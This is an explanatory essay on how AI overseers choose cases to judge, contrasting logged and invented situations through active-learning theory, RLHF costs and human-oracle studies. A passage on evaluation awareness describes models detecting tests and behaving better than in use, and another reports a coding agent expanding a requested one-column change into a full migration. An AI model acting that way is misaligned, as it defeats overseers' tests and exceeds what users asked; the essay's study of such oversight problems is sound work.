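# Should AI overseers judge invented situations or only encountered ones?

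## What an overseer judges and where the cases come from

An overseer is a person, or a model standing in for a person, whose judgements train or test an AI system. Each judgement, or verdict, is a label such as "acceptable", a score, or a choice between two options. A query is a case that an overseer is asked to judge. Verdicts take time and money, so anyone who oversees an AI system has to choose which cases to have judged.

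Suppose a company can afford 1,000 human verdicts on its coding assistant, a program that edits files and runs commands at a developer's request. It could take the 1,000 cases from its logs of past sessions. These would be encountered cases, situations that arose in real use. Or it could have a language model write 1,000 situations, including some that no user has brought yet, such as one where a person who may lack the authority orders the assistant to wipe a live database. These would be invented cases, which exist only so that someone can judge them or test a system with them.

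Logs contain far more cases than 1,000 verdicts can cover. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions on GitHub, holds 635,886 sessions, so 1,000 verdicts would cover about one in 636. The average session has roughly 119 log entries, and an overseer has to understand many of them before judging anything.

### Why verdicts are scarce, and what they are for

The money or time a verdict takes depends mostly on how much the overseer has to read and know. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, one human label cost about 8 cents. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues put the cost of a human choice between two chatbot replies at about $1.30 in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that covers 44 occupations, experts took over an hour on average for each comparison of finished work. Judging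 a long coding session is probably closer to the GDPval comparisons than to labeling a comment.

The company can use its verdicts to train the assistant. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out, with people ranking different outputs of a model. Developers then usually fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how an overseer would score behaviour. It gives each output a number r. In the usual form, the predicted probability that an overseer prefers output A to output B is

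1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The reward model can score any number of outputs that no person reads, and training pushes the assistant towards the high-scoring ones. A mistake in 1,000 verdicts can therefore affect the assistant's behaviour well beyond those 1,000 cases. Some methods, including Banerjee and colleagues' method, skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences, but they depend on the same verdicts.

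The other use is testing, where the verdicts inform a decision, such as whether to release the assistant, but do not change the assistant itself. Here the choice of cases determines what the result means. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly run pre-release tests on a mix of synthetic, hand-written and real prompts, chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such a set shows how a system performs under stress. To learn how often the assistant will fail in ordinary use, the company needs cases in roughly the proportions in which users bring them.

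### Three settings from learning theory

Learning theorists have studied a simplified form of the company's choice since the 1980s. Let X be the set of all possible cases, μ the probability distribution with which cases arise in use, and f the overseer's rule, so that f(x) is 1 if the overseer would accept case x and 0 otherwise. A learning program has to produce its own rule using only verdicts from f. Its error is the probability that the two rules disagree on a case drawn from μ. In passive learning, the program gets verdicts on cases drawn at random from μ. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) sets out this framework and compares passive learning, as the baseline, with programs that choose which cases to get verdicts on.

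The freest of these programs may construct any case in X and ask for its label. This method, called membership query synthesis, goes back to Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In Angluin's poker example, the program has to learn when one hand beats another, and it can query any two hands with no card in common. One query might be whether a hand with a pair of twos beats a hand with a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. Nobody needs to have dealt those hands. Angluin already noted that a program learning to recognise tumours might struggle to generate a complete simulated X-ray for an expert to read.

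Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, kept the program closer to real data. Their program draws an unlabelled case from μ, which often takes little effort, and only then decides whether to request a label. It requests one when the case falls in its region of uncertainty, where at least two rules fit every verdict so far but disagree about the case. This method, called stream-based selection, suits speech recognition well because recordings are plentiful and labelling them is laborious. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking the individual sounds in one minute of speech takes nearly seven hours.

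In pool-based querying the program has a fixed collection of unlabelled cases in front of it and ranks them all before choosing. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, had a pool of 319,463 news titles and wanted classifiers for rare topics, such as stories about bonds. Random choice works badly here. If one text in 1,000 is on the topic, a random 500 will usually contain none (the chance is about 61%). Their program instead started from three titles on the topic and repeated the following loop:

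1. Estimate, for every title in the pool, the probability that it is on the topic.
2. Pick the four titles with estimates nearest to one half, two above and two below.
3. Obtain their labels and fit a new classifier to all the labels so far.

After 249 rounds the program had used 999 labels, almost exactly the company's budget. Its acquisition function, a score for how useful labelling a case would be, was nearness to one half. High-scoring cases lie close to the decision boundary, the line between cases that receive one label and those that receive another.

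Lewis and Gale also explained that they filtered existing texts because a text made up by a learning program would probably mean nothing to a human teacher. That worry kept synthesis uncommon for years. By 2021, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *A Survey on Active Deep Learning*, saw a possible solution in generative networks, which learn to imitate real data. Language models have since made fluent invented text easy to produce.

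For the coding assistant, drawing cases from stored logs is pool-based querying, and flagging sessions as they come in would be stream-based selection. Having a model write the cases is synthesis, though often in a loose sense. Angluin's learner uses earlier answers to build each query. By contrast, when Banerjee and colleagues had a model write conversations, they gave it random personas for the user and used no acquisition function to select the conversations most worth judging. Inventing cases makes better queries possible, but someone still has to work out which cases to invent.

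### Degrees of invention

The company also has more than two options, because a case can be partly invented.

Logged sessions are the least invented cases an overseer can judge. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer pushed back against a coding agent. In one episode, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. The episode was real, but people's choices determined which sessions were in the collection. Some came from *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers only developers who opted in to public logging and so leans towards early adopters.

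A developer can also get new behaviour in a real situation by keeping a real conversation and replacing only the last reply, as Williams and colleagues did with an unreleased model.

Editing goes further when a real incident becomes a test task. Coding benchmarks often take a reported problem from an open-source project, together with the code that fixed it and the tests that came with the fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that these parts do not always match. People wrote them while collaborating, often through long exchanges, and did not intend them for use as test tasks. A test written to check one specific change may reject another valid solution.

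Entirely invented cases contain no details from any particular event, but their writers may know the field very well. The professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks had 14 years of experience on average and based the tasks on their own work. Banerjee and colleagues used model-written conversations that were not based on an actual job.

A written case can also become a staged scenario, in which the tested system acts inside the invented situation, often with simulated users and tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents this way before customers use them. The agent chooses which tools to call and in what order, and tools that depend on stored records return synthetic replies in the correct format.

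Cases that a program computes without any author are the furthest from real use. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had a neural network generate images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images showed hybrids that were not characters.

### What has to carry over to real use

If the company wrote a paragraph for an overseer about the developer whose one-column change turned into a migration, the overseer might judge it more leniently or more severely than the real episode. The developer had a project at stake and had to deal with the result, and someone reading the paragraph has neither concern.

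For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review patches as they would in real life. The patches included 47 by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted about 68% of these. The other verdicts were not necessarily wrong, since the reviewers lacked their usual automated checks, the issues were old, and maintainers can reasonably differ over code quality. Still, a gap of that size on identical code is a reason not to treat a hypothetical verdict as a real one. Sometimes people may have no settled view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often construct their answers on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent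 annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Even if every verdict is faithful, the rule that a model learns from them may not hold in deployment. After many verdicts against needless migrations, a reward model might give low scores to all migrations, including those that users want. Wang and Dughmi describe the extreme case, in which the learner has no samples from the deployment distribution μ and no other knowledge of it. Real use may then consist entirely of cases away from its queries, and it would learn nothing useful from the answers. So a program that is free to invent any case still needs some encountered ones, though these can be unlabelled. Training also changes the system whose behaviour the reward model has to score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the trained system's unusual outputs among the common sources of error in preference data,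 and suggests collecting more data as training goes on and adding adversarial prompts.

The assistant may also behave differently in a staged case than in use. Models sometimes infer that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and change their behaviour. Williams and colleagues count this awareness among the central weaknesses of traditional tests. An assistant that detects the staging might make only the one-column change in the test, yet launch a migration in a customer's project. Unrealistic surroundings can also change an assistant's behaviour without any such awareness, because a synthetic tool reply may differ from what the real tool would return. At Nubank, most of the engineering effort went into integration, and the company combines simulation with live evaluation before deciding on deployment.

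These problems are separate, so solving one does not solve the others. Even a perfectly realistic staged scenario helps little if the overseer misreads the transcript, and a careful overseer cannot correct for an assistant that behaved better than it normally would.

### Who gives the verdict

The company in the example pays people to judge, but many researchers now give most of the judging to a model and have people check a sample, because models cost much less. In the TikTok study, human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28.

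| Study | Cases | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Real coding sessions | GPT-5.4; its labels matched those of two human experts 82% of the time on a sample of 100 episodes |
| Williams and colleagues | Real conversations, with and without a new reply | GPT-5 graders, for every label |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Model-written conversations, against human preference data | One model labelled the synthetic pairs and another scored the results; two of the researchers checked 50 of its comparisons per task |
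| Patwardhan and colleagues | Tasks by professionals | Experts in the same occupation; a model grader agreed with them 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 71% |
| *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* | AI-written patches for old issues | Four human maintainers, after an automated screen |

A finding based on a model's verdicts shows how that model judges. It is evidence about how people judge only to the extent that someone has compared the two, and comparisons on small samples can be rough. The same caution applies to older work such as Lewis and Gale's experiment, in which the program looked up labels that came from the news agency's keywords and no teacher read the titles.

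Logged cases also don't always include a human verdict. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes that AI agents had proposed to popular projects. Among those with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 58.77% and humans alone reviewed 10.14%. Some maintainers may have looked at changes without leaving a comment. But a company that searches such records for past approvals to save on its 1,000 verdicts would often collect other models' verdicts.

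## What a learner gains by inventing its own questions

### A cut-off on a line

Suppose the coding assistant's overseer judges each session by the share of changed lines that the developer did not ask for. The overseer accepts the session if this share is at or below some cut-off θ and rejects it otherwise. A learning program has to find θ. Assume at first that the shares in real sessions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an estimate within 0.001 of θ misjudges at most one session in 1,000.

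If the program gets verdicts on random sessions, it learns only that θ lies between the highest share accepted so far and the lowest share rejected. That gap narrows only when a session happens to fall inside it. A random session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing within 0.001 below θ, so the program needs about 1,000 verdicts on average to get one there, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of at least one.

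A program that can make up cases can use bisection. It submits a session with a share of 0.5, then one with 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the verdict, and so on. Each verdict halves the range that can contain θ, so ten verdicts leave a range 1/1,024 wide. If the company will tolerate an error of ε, random labelling takes a number of verdicts proportional to 1/ε, while bisection takes about log₂(1/ε). Cutting the error from about one in a thousand to one in a million would take a thousand times as many verdicts with random labelling, but only ten more with bisection.

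This is the classic example of what a program can gain by choosing its queries, but it gives little reason to invent any. The company could take 10,000 unlabelled sessions from its logs, sort them by their share of unrequested lines, and bisect the sorted list. That would take 14 verdicts, four more than with invented sessions. Neighbours in the list are 0.0001 apart on average, and the chance that no session falls within 0.001 below θ is about one in 22,000.

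The pool also has an advantage when real sessions are spread unevenly. If nine in ten had shares below 0.01, a range 0.001 wide in that region could hold about 9% of all sessions, and a program that stopped narrowing its search at that width might misjudge many of them. Bisecting a sorted list of real sessions avoids this because each step halves the number still in doubt.

### Lines in the plane

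The case for inventing questions begins when the overseer also considers a second number, the share of the project's files that the session touched, and accepts a higher value of one number if the other is lower. Each session is then a point in a plane, and a straight line separates the acceptable sessions from the rest. Theorists call such a rule, in any number of dimensions, a halfspace or linear classifier.

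Wang and Dughmi compare how many labels a program needs to learn a halfspace in two dimensions. If it can only query cases from a pool, the number grows as 1/ε, which is no better in order than labelling randomly chosen cases. If it may ask about any point, the number grows as log(1/ε). Both rates are for the least favourable distribution of real cases.

A pool can be of little help, for example when 1,000 equally common cases lie along an arc. Because the arc bulges outward, a straight line can separate any one case from the other 999. The overseer might therefore reject exactly one case, and it could be any of them. To get its error below one in 1,000, a program must identify that case. Each "acceptable" verdict rules out only the case it was given for, so the program may need as many as 999 verdicts.

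A program that may ask about points off the arc can use the geometry. If the overseer accepts all three corners of a triangle, every case inside the triangle is acceptable too, and the same holds for rejection. Wang and Dughmi turn this into a procedure that works for any finite set of cases in the plane:

1. Find a centrepoint, a point such that every line through it has at least a third of the cases on each side, and draw a suitable frame around the cases with this point in the middle.
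2. Ask about the four corners of the frame. If three get the same verdict, the triangle between them settles at least a third of the cases.
3. Otherwise the verdict changes along two opposite sides of the frame. Ask about the centre and the midpoints of those two sides.

Whatever the answers, these seven queries settle at least a twelfth of the cases, and the program then repeats the round on the rest. For 10,000 cases, it needs at most about 740 queries, compared with 9,999 in the worst case when queries must come from a pool. For a million cases, it needs at most about 1,100. The proof was designed to be simple, so better procedures probably need far fewer queries. The proof also relies on features of the plane, but Wang and Dughmi cite a 2020 result by Hopkins and others that gives a nearly optimal logarithmic number of queries for halfspaces in any dimension.

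Real cases may be easier to learn from than the arc. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) studies cases that follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in d dimensions. Earlier work had shown that if the boundary splits these cases in half, about d log(1/ε) labels suffice without invented queries. But if only a fraction p of cases gets the rarer verdict, a pool-based program needs about d/p labels, apart from logarithmic factors, unless its pool is exponentially large in d. Invented queries reduce this to about 1/p + d. With 50 features and one rejection in 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, a pool-based program would need 50,000 labels and one that invents queries would need 1,050.

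When cases vary along many dimensions, two random ones have almost nothing in common. If a fraction p of the pool would be rejected, finding one rejected case takes about 1/p queries, and it hardly helps in finding the next because no other case in the pool resembles it closely. In d dimensions, the program has to repeat the search about d times before it can tell which way the boundary between accepted and rejected cases faces. If it can construct cases, it can make close variants of a rejected case instead of searching the pool for them.

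Even then, the learner usually needs about 1/p queries to find the first rejected case. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that it can skip this search if an existing dataset supplies a few examples of the rare verdict. This suggests that the company could start from known failures and invent cases around them, although the rarest failures may be missing from its logs.

### Which rules reward invention

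In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) found a number that determines when a pool is enough, at least when verdicts contain no errors. The star number of a family of rules is the largest s for which the family contains a base rule and s variants, and there are s cases, such that each variant disagrees with the base rule on exactly one case, a different one for each variant. If s has no upper limit, the star number is infinite. On the arc, the base rule accepts every case and each variant rejects a different one. An arc has room for any number of cases, so halfspaces in the plane have an infinite star number.

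A cut-off on a line has a star number of 2, because only the nearest case on each side can change its label alone. Moving the cut-off past a more distant case also changes the label of the nearer one.

Hanneke and Yang proved that, to reach error ε, pool-based learning needs only about log(1/ε) labels when the star number is finite, and at least on the order of 1/ε when it is infinite. They assumed an unlimited supply of unlabelled cases, so longer logs of encountered cases would not improve the worst case.

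| Family of rules | Star number | Labels from a pool | Labels with free invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on a line | 2 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Straight line in the plane | infinite | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Interval of any width | infinite | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Interval of width at least w | about 2/w | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |

An interval rule accepts the cases between two points on a line and rejects all others. Inventing questions does not help a learner find the interval if it can be arbitrarily narrow. A rejection at one point leaves every narrow interval elsewhere possible, and no single query can test many of them at once. Angluin had already made the same argument for a family of rules that each accept a single string of n zeros and ones. An adversary who answers "no" as long as possible forces 2ⁿ − 1 queries, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20. An overseer's rule could have this form if it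 contained an exception for one exact combination of circumstances.

The result changes if the company knows that the interval lies between 0 and 1 and is at least 0.1 wide. At least one of nine evenly spaced queries must fall inside it. Seven steps of bisection for each end then locate that end to within 0.001, for a total of at most 23 verdicts.

The star number does not predict what free invention can achieve, as the line in the plane shows. Wang and Dughmi tried replacing it with the number of invented queries that someone who already knew the rule would need to pin down the labels, but found a counterexample. In it, each rule's boundary is a flat line at its own height with a triangular bump at one of k positions. Someone who knows the rule needs two queries, one just above the flat line and one just below it, because the height identifies the rule. A learner who doesn't know the rule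 must either check the positions one at a time for the bump or search for the right height among k·2ᵏ possibilities. Both take on the order of k queries, and mixing them does no better. Wang and Dughmi conjecture, but have not proved, that the power of free invention depends on whether a fixed number of queries can always halve the set of labellings still possible.

### Why the learner still needs real cases

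Invented queries cannot show which cases matter in use. Suppose ten steps of bisection have placed θ in a range 0.001 wide, and the program uses the midpoint as its estimate. It has no logs or other information about real sessions. If every real session has the same share of unrequested lines, and that share lies between the estimate and θ, the program will misjudge all of them. More queries would narrow the gap between the estimate and θ but would not close it.

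Wang and Dughmi guard against this in their procedure for the plane, which starts with a sample of unlabelled cases from real use, on the order of (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) of them. For ε = 0.001, that means about 7,000, times a constant. The program then uses invented queries to work out the labels of these real cases with fewer verdicts than judging each one would take. The company still has to collect roughly as much raw data as before.

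The results so far also assume that some rule in the family matches the overseer exactly. Agnostic learning drops that assumption, and the program aims only to do about as well as the best rule in the family. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) summarises Feldman's 2009 result that, if nothing is known about the distribution of real cases, a program can agnostically learn a family efficiently from random examples whenever it can do so with membership queries. "Efficiently" here refers to computing time, so the result does not contradict the saving in verdicts for halfspaces.

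When the distribution is known, queries can help a lot. If a rule depends on only k of n yes-or-no features, a program with queries can learn it under the uniform distribution in time that grows roughly as 2ᵏ times a polynomial in n. With random examples alone, theorists believe the time must grow roughly as nᵏ. If five of 100 features matter, 2ᵏ is 32 and nᵏ is ten billion.

A cautious company might want the program to check its assumption about the distribution and to give no answer if the assumption fails. Lange and Qiao proved that this check removes most of the advantage, because whatever such a program can learn with queries, another program can learn from random examples in at most polynomially more time. Their proof uses the checking program to tell labels that follow a rule from labels that are pure noise. It needs no real queries, because it answers the program's queries with coin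 flips and passes on only the examples whose labels agree with the flips. If the labels are noise, the remaining examples still look uniform, so the program has to return a rule, and that rule does no better than guessing. If the labels follow a rule, the program either finds an accurate one or detects that the examples are skewed.

### Rules that no efficient learner can find

Some families of rules can't be learned in realistic computing time, even by a program that can ask about any example it chooses. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) showed this with encryption. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose the rule to learn is decryption, so that a coded message gets the label 1 if it decrypts to 1. A membership query then means asking the key holder to decrypt a message the learner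 chose. Cryptographers design some systems to withstand this attack, and an efficient learner for the rule would break them.

If it is hard to invert RSA encryption, factor certain large numbers, or solve a related problem about squares in modular arithmetic, then no efficient program can learn general Boolean formulas with membership queries. This is also true of context-free grammars and several other families.

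Angluin and Kharitonov's second argument uses digital signatures. In their construction, every real case carries a signature that nobody can forge, and the rule rejects any case without a valid one. A learner that asks about an invented case is therefore always told "reject". The only other cases it can ask about are ones it has already seen with their labels, so its queries teach it nothing new. Assuming that suitably strong one-way functions exist, they concluded that membership queries will not help with Boolean formulas in two standard forms, CNF and DNF. Either a program can already learn these formulas without queries, at least when the rule and the distribution are not too complex, or it cannot learn them even with queries.

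Another of their observations supports letting a learner invent its questions. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a limited number of states. Programs can learn such machines efficiently if they may ask about any string. Under the same kind of assumption, they cannot always do so if they may ask only about strings from a restricted set of real cases, so the useful queries can be the ones about cases that never occur.

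*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit for neural networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can learn every network of a certain fixed depth, even if it can query any input and gets exact numerical outputs. Networks with one hidden layer are learnable this way. All these proofs concern the hardest members of a family, and an overseer's actual rule may be much easier to learn. But they mean that being free to choose queries doesn't guarantee efficient learning of rules as flexible as a neural network.

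### What wrong verdicts do to the rate

Plain bisection works poorly when verdicts can be mistaken. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 35%, and a single error sends the search into a range that does not contain θ.

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) gives a way to keep the logarithmic rate. It considers halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, with verdicts that flip independently with a fixed probability ρ below one half. In two dimensions, the program assigns a probability to every direction the boundary could have and asks the question for which the two answers are equally likely. With ρ = 0.1, it multiplies the probability of each direction that agrees with the verdict by 1.8 and that of each other direction by 0.2. No direction's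 probability ever drops to zero, so later verdicts can make up for a wrong one. For d dimensions, the program solves d − 1 of these two-dimensional problems and combines the results.

The number of queries is on the order of d(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The number therefore still grows logarithmically when verdicts are noisy, but noise changes the constant factor, which can be large. By Shannon's formula for noisy channels, a verdict with a 10% error rate carries about 0.53 bits. A search that needs ten perfect verdicts therefore needs about 19 at a 10% error rate and about 340 at a 40% error rate.

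Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer is simpler and also works, but it takes more queries. In simulations without human respondents, with 10% noise and 25 or 50 dimensions, the reweighting program's error was about a hundredth that of random queries and two other common methods.

Both remedies depend on errors being independent. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) raises the question of whether mistakes are persistent, meaning that a repeated question gets the same wrong answer. If they are, a majority vote is useless. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) handles a mild form of persistence, in which each case's label is made wrong or left right at random and then stays that way, so other cases still give good information. Neither model covers an overseer who misunderstands a whole type of situation and would therefore make the same mistake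 on all the similar cases.

Errors may also be more common on invented cases than on real ones. Without noise (errors in the verdicts), a program can find the rare verdict with few queries by asking about cases extremely far from the real data. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that a tiny amount of noise makes this method fail. Almost no real cases lie that far out, so every verdict there could be worthless while the overall error rate stayed close to zero.

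### What the theorems assume about the overseer

The overseer in these theorems is a function that labels every possible case. In the example with two shares, one corner of the natural frame is a session in which every changed line is unrequested and no file has changed. Such a session cannot exist, and it is unclear how an overseer should label it.

Theorists have weakened the assumption in several ways. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018), on learning which of two items a person prefers, considers a "limited" oracle that answers "I don't know" to some queries and a "malicious" one that answers some incorrectly. The limited oracle corresponds to a user who does not know the items well enough to answer, and the malicious one to a user who misreads a question or gets annoyed. A program that can learn exactly from the malicious oracle can also learn from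 the limited one.

*Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) describes a different compromise, which allows only queries that resemble real examples. If cases are lists of yes-or-no features, an r-local query differs from some real example in at most r of them. Changing only who gave the order in a logged session would be a 1-local query. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, each further permitted change makes the learner strictly more powerful, so a learner restricted to queries close to real cases can't learn everything it could if it were free to invent any query.

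Counting queries also assumes that every verdict takes the same effort. With a single cut-off, bisection took 10 verdicts and the pool took 14, so inventing cases saves effort only if judging an invented case takes less than 1.4 times as much effort as judging a logged one. With 10,000 cases on the arc, it could still save effort if judging an invented case took 13 times as much. But an efficient learner soon asks mostly about cases close to the decision boundary, which people struggled to judge when researchers first tried this with a human overseer.

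## Why people could not answer some invented questions

### A program that answered every query

In 1990, Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, used bisection to train neural networks. Each network had a layer of hidden units, and each hidden unit checked on which side of a flat boundary an input fell. An output unit combined these checks into a yes or a no. The learning program had to copy an existing target network. It could get the target's answer for any input, but it could not see the target's boundaries. It worked as follows:

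1. Take two training examples to which the target gives different answers. At least one boundary must cross the straight line between them.
2. Ask for the label of the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat until the crossing point is precise enough.
3. Move slightly away from that point in several directions and search for the boundary again. With n inputs, n points on the boundary fix its position.
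4. Repeat with other pairs to find other boundaries, then fit the output unit to labelled examples.

Baum had proved that this works for targets with up to four hidden units. In larger networks the search can miss some boundaries, because several may cross the same line, but it missed few in the experiments. With 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, the program found at least 197 boundaries in each of five trials, and its copies were at least 98% accurate. On two smaller targets it took an hour and a half to reach 99%. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network on labelled examples, ran for 150 hours on these targets and fitted only 90% of the training data. It also had less information, since it could not query the target.

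The target network answered the queries itself, so every input had a label, however odd. In two other tests, Baum and Lang had to create the missing labels. In one, the program had to learn parity, which is whether a string of 200 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The midpoint between two such strings usually contains halves, so it has no parity. Baum and Lang therefore extended the rule to fractional inputs, and the program reached 99.7% accuracy. In the other test, the training examples lay on two interleaved spirals, and Baum and Lang labeled every point in the plane, including the gaps between the spirals.

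People who label handwriting have no such extended rule to consult. But Baum's *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) suggested that for most problems of interest a learner could get its answers "by appeal to a human expert".

### People in the program's place

Baum and Lang then tried the method on handwritten characters, with people answering the questions. They reported the failure in their 1992 paper, *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*. The details here are second-hand, from later papers that describe the failure in different ways.

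*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) says that many of the images contained no recognisable character. Settles later described the problem in nearly the same words. None of these accounts gives the number of people who answered or how often they disagreed, so it is unclear which problem was more common.

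Ambiguous images and unrecognisable ones cause different problems. If an image could be a 5 or a 7, the question makes sense and one of the two answers may be right, but a person may answer differently the next time. Angluin and colleagues point out that psychologists find people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. If an image shows no character, every available label is wrong. Collecting more answers won't help, so the form needs an extra option such as "neither".

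The coding assistant's overseer could be asked to judge both debatable situations and impossible ones. For example, a developer might ask for a fix to the login page, and the assistant might also repair a related fault in the sign-up page. This could easily happen, and reasonable overseers could disagree about whether the extra repair was acceptable. But a session in which the assistant changes 40 lines without changing any file is impossible, so a verdict on it would be meaningless.

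Freund and colleagues responded to the 1992 failure by having the program choose among real inputs. Like Cohn and colleagues' program, theirs asks for a label only where rules that fit all the answers so far disagree. It checks for disagreement by picking two such rules at random. This keeps impossible sessions from reaching the overseer, but ambiguous ones still do, probably in high proportion, because two rules that both fit the earlier answers tend to disagree near the decision boundary. Freund and colleagues' analysis assumes that every answer is correct, so it doesn't cover ambiguous sessions.

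Inventing queries causes no such trouble when an experiment supplies the answers. Settles describes a laboratory robot that King and others built in 2004 to study yeast. Its program invented combinations of a yeast mutant and a growth medium, and the robot tested whether the yeast grew. The materials cost about a hundredth of what randomly generated experiments would have cost. Experiments can also answer some questions about a coding assistant. A computer can run the tests to find out whether an invented change makes them fail, but a person still has to judge whether the developer would have wanted the change.

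### Why efficient queries are hard to judge

Suppose the program is searching for the point between an image of a 5 and an image of a 7 where people stop seeing one and start seeing the other. The midpoint is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two images, which looks like a faint double exposure, unlike any character people write. Most images on a straight line between two real ones look like this, so the program's first query can be unrecognisable.

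The later queries are also hard because they lie close to the boundary where the label changes. Let t be the share of the 7 in the mixture, and suppose the boundary is at some value of t between 0 and 1. After k answers, bisection has narrowed the range to a width of 1/2ᵏ, and the next query lies in the middle of it, on average a quarter of that width from the boundary. Each correct answer therefore makes the next question harder. A program that asked about random mixtures would waste most of its queries, but people could answer most of them easily.

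Chen and colleagues' method for noisy verdicts kept the number of queries logarithmic, but it does not solve this problem because it assumes a fixed error rate below one half. Here, the error rate approaches one half as the search succeeds.

### How many answers one hard case takes

Suppose a person judges a case correctly with probability p, slightly above one half, and the company asks n people and takes the majority answer. The number of correct answers has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the mean has to lie about 1.645 standard deviations above n/2, which gives

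n ≈ 1.645² · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

With p = 0.55, this is 2.706 × 0.2475 / 0.0025, or about 270 independent answers. The company's 1,000 verdicts would be enough to settle three such cases. At 8 cents a label, the price in the TikTok study, one case would cost about $22. If each answer took an expert an hour, one case would take 270 hours. A better way of combining answers than a majority vote could need fewer answers. But by Shannon's formula, an answer that is right 55% of the time carries only about 0.007 bits, so even a perfect method would need roughly 140 answers to gain one bit.

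The formula also shows how quickly n grows during a search. Very near the boundary, halving the distance roughly halves p − ½, which quadruples n. To put numbers on the 5 and the 7, suppose each person's cut-off varies around the true one with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the chance of a correct answer at the average distance for each step.

| Query | Average distance from boundary | Chance that one answer is right | Answers for a 95% reliable majority |
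|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 99% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 89% | 3 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 73% | 11 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 62% | about 45 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 56% | about 175 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 53% | about 700 |

Six perfect answers would narrow the range to 1/64 of its original size. With these people's imperfect answers, finding one point on one boundary takes about 935 answers, nearly the company's whole budget. Baum and Lang's method needs n such points for each boundary.

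All this assumes the errors are independent and not persistent. One person who sees the same blur 270 times will probably remember the first answer and repeat it. Asking 270 different people avoids that, but they may share a misunderstanding. If each has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of the 270 will be wrong 95% of the time, and adding more votes will make the wrong answer look more certain.

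When errors are persistent but random, a program can instead ask about many related cases and use some answers to correct errors in others. Angluin and colleagues cite a method by Ron and Rubinfeld that learns finite automata this way despite a high error rate.

### Letting people say "I don't know"

The 1992 failure led Angluin and colleagues to define the limited membership query, which may be answered "I don't know" but otherwise must be answered correctly. In their model, an adversary chooses which questions get "I don't know", up to a set number, and asking one of them again gets the same reply.

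These non-answers can increase the number of queries a program needs. Suppose the overseer accepts a session only if it has all the required features, and the program has to find out which of 20 possible features are required. The program starts with a session that has all 20 and removes one at a time. If the verdict changes to "reject", the removed feature is required. With complete answers, this takes 21 queries. If the overseer says "I don't know", the program has to remove more features from that session. Angluin and colleagues proved that n features and ℓ non-answers require at most nℓ + n + 1 queries, which is 221 for 20 features and ten non-answers.

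Some of that extra work is unavoidable. If the overseer can't judge the complete session or any of the 20 sessions with just one feature missing, an adversary can force any program to ask at least 189 more questions that the overseer does answer.

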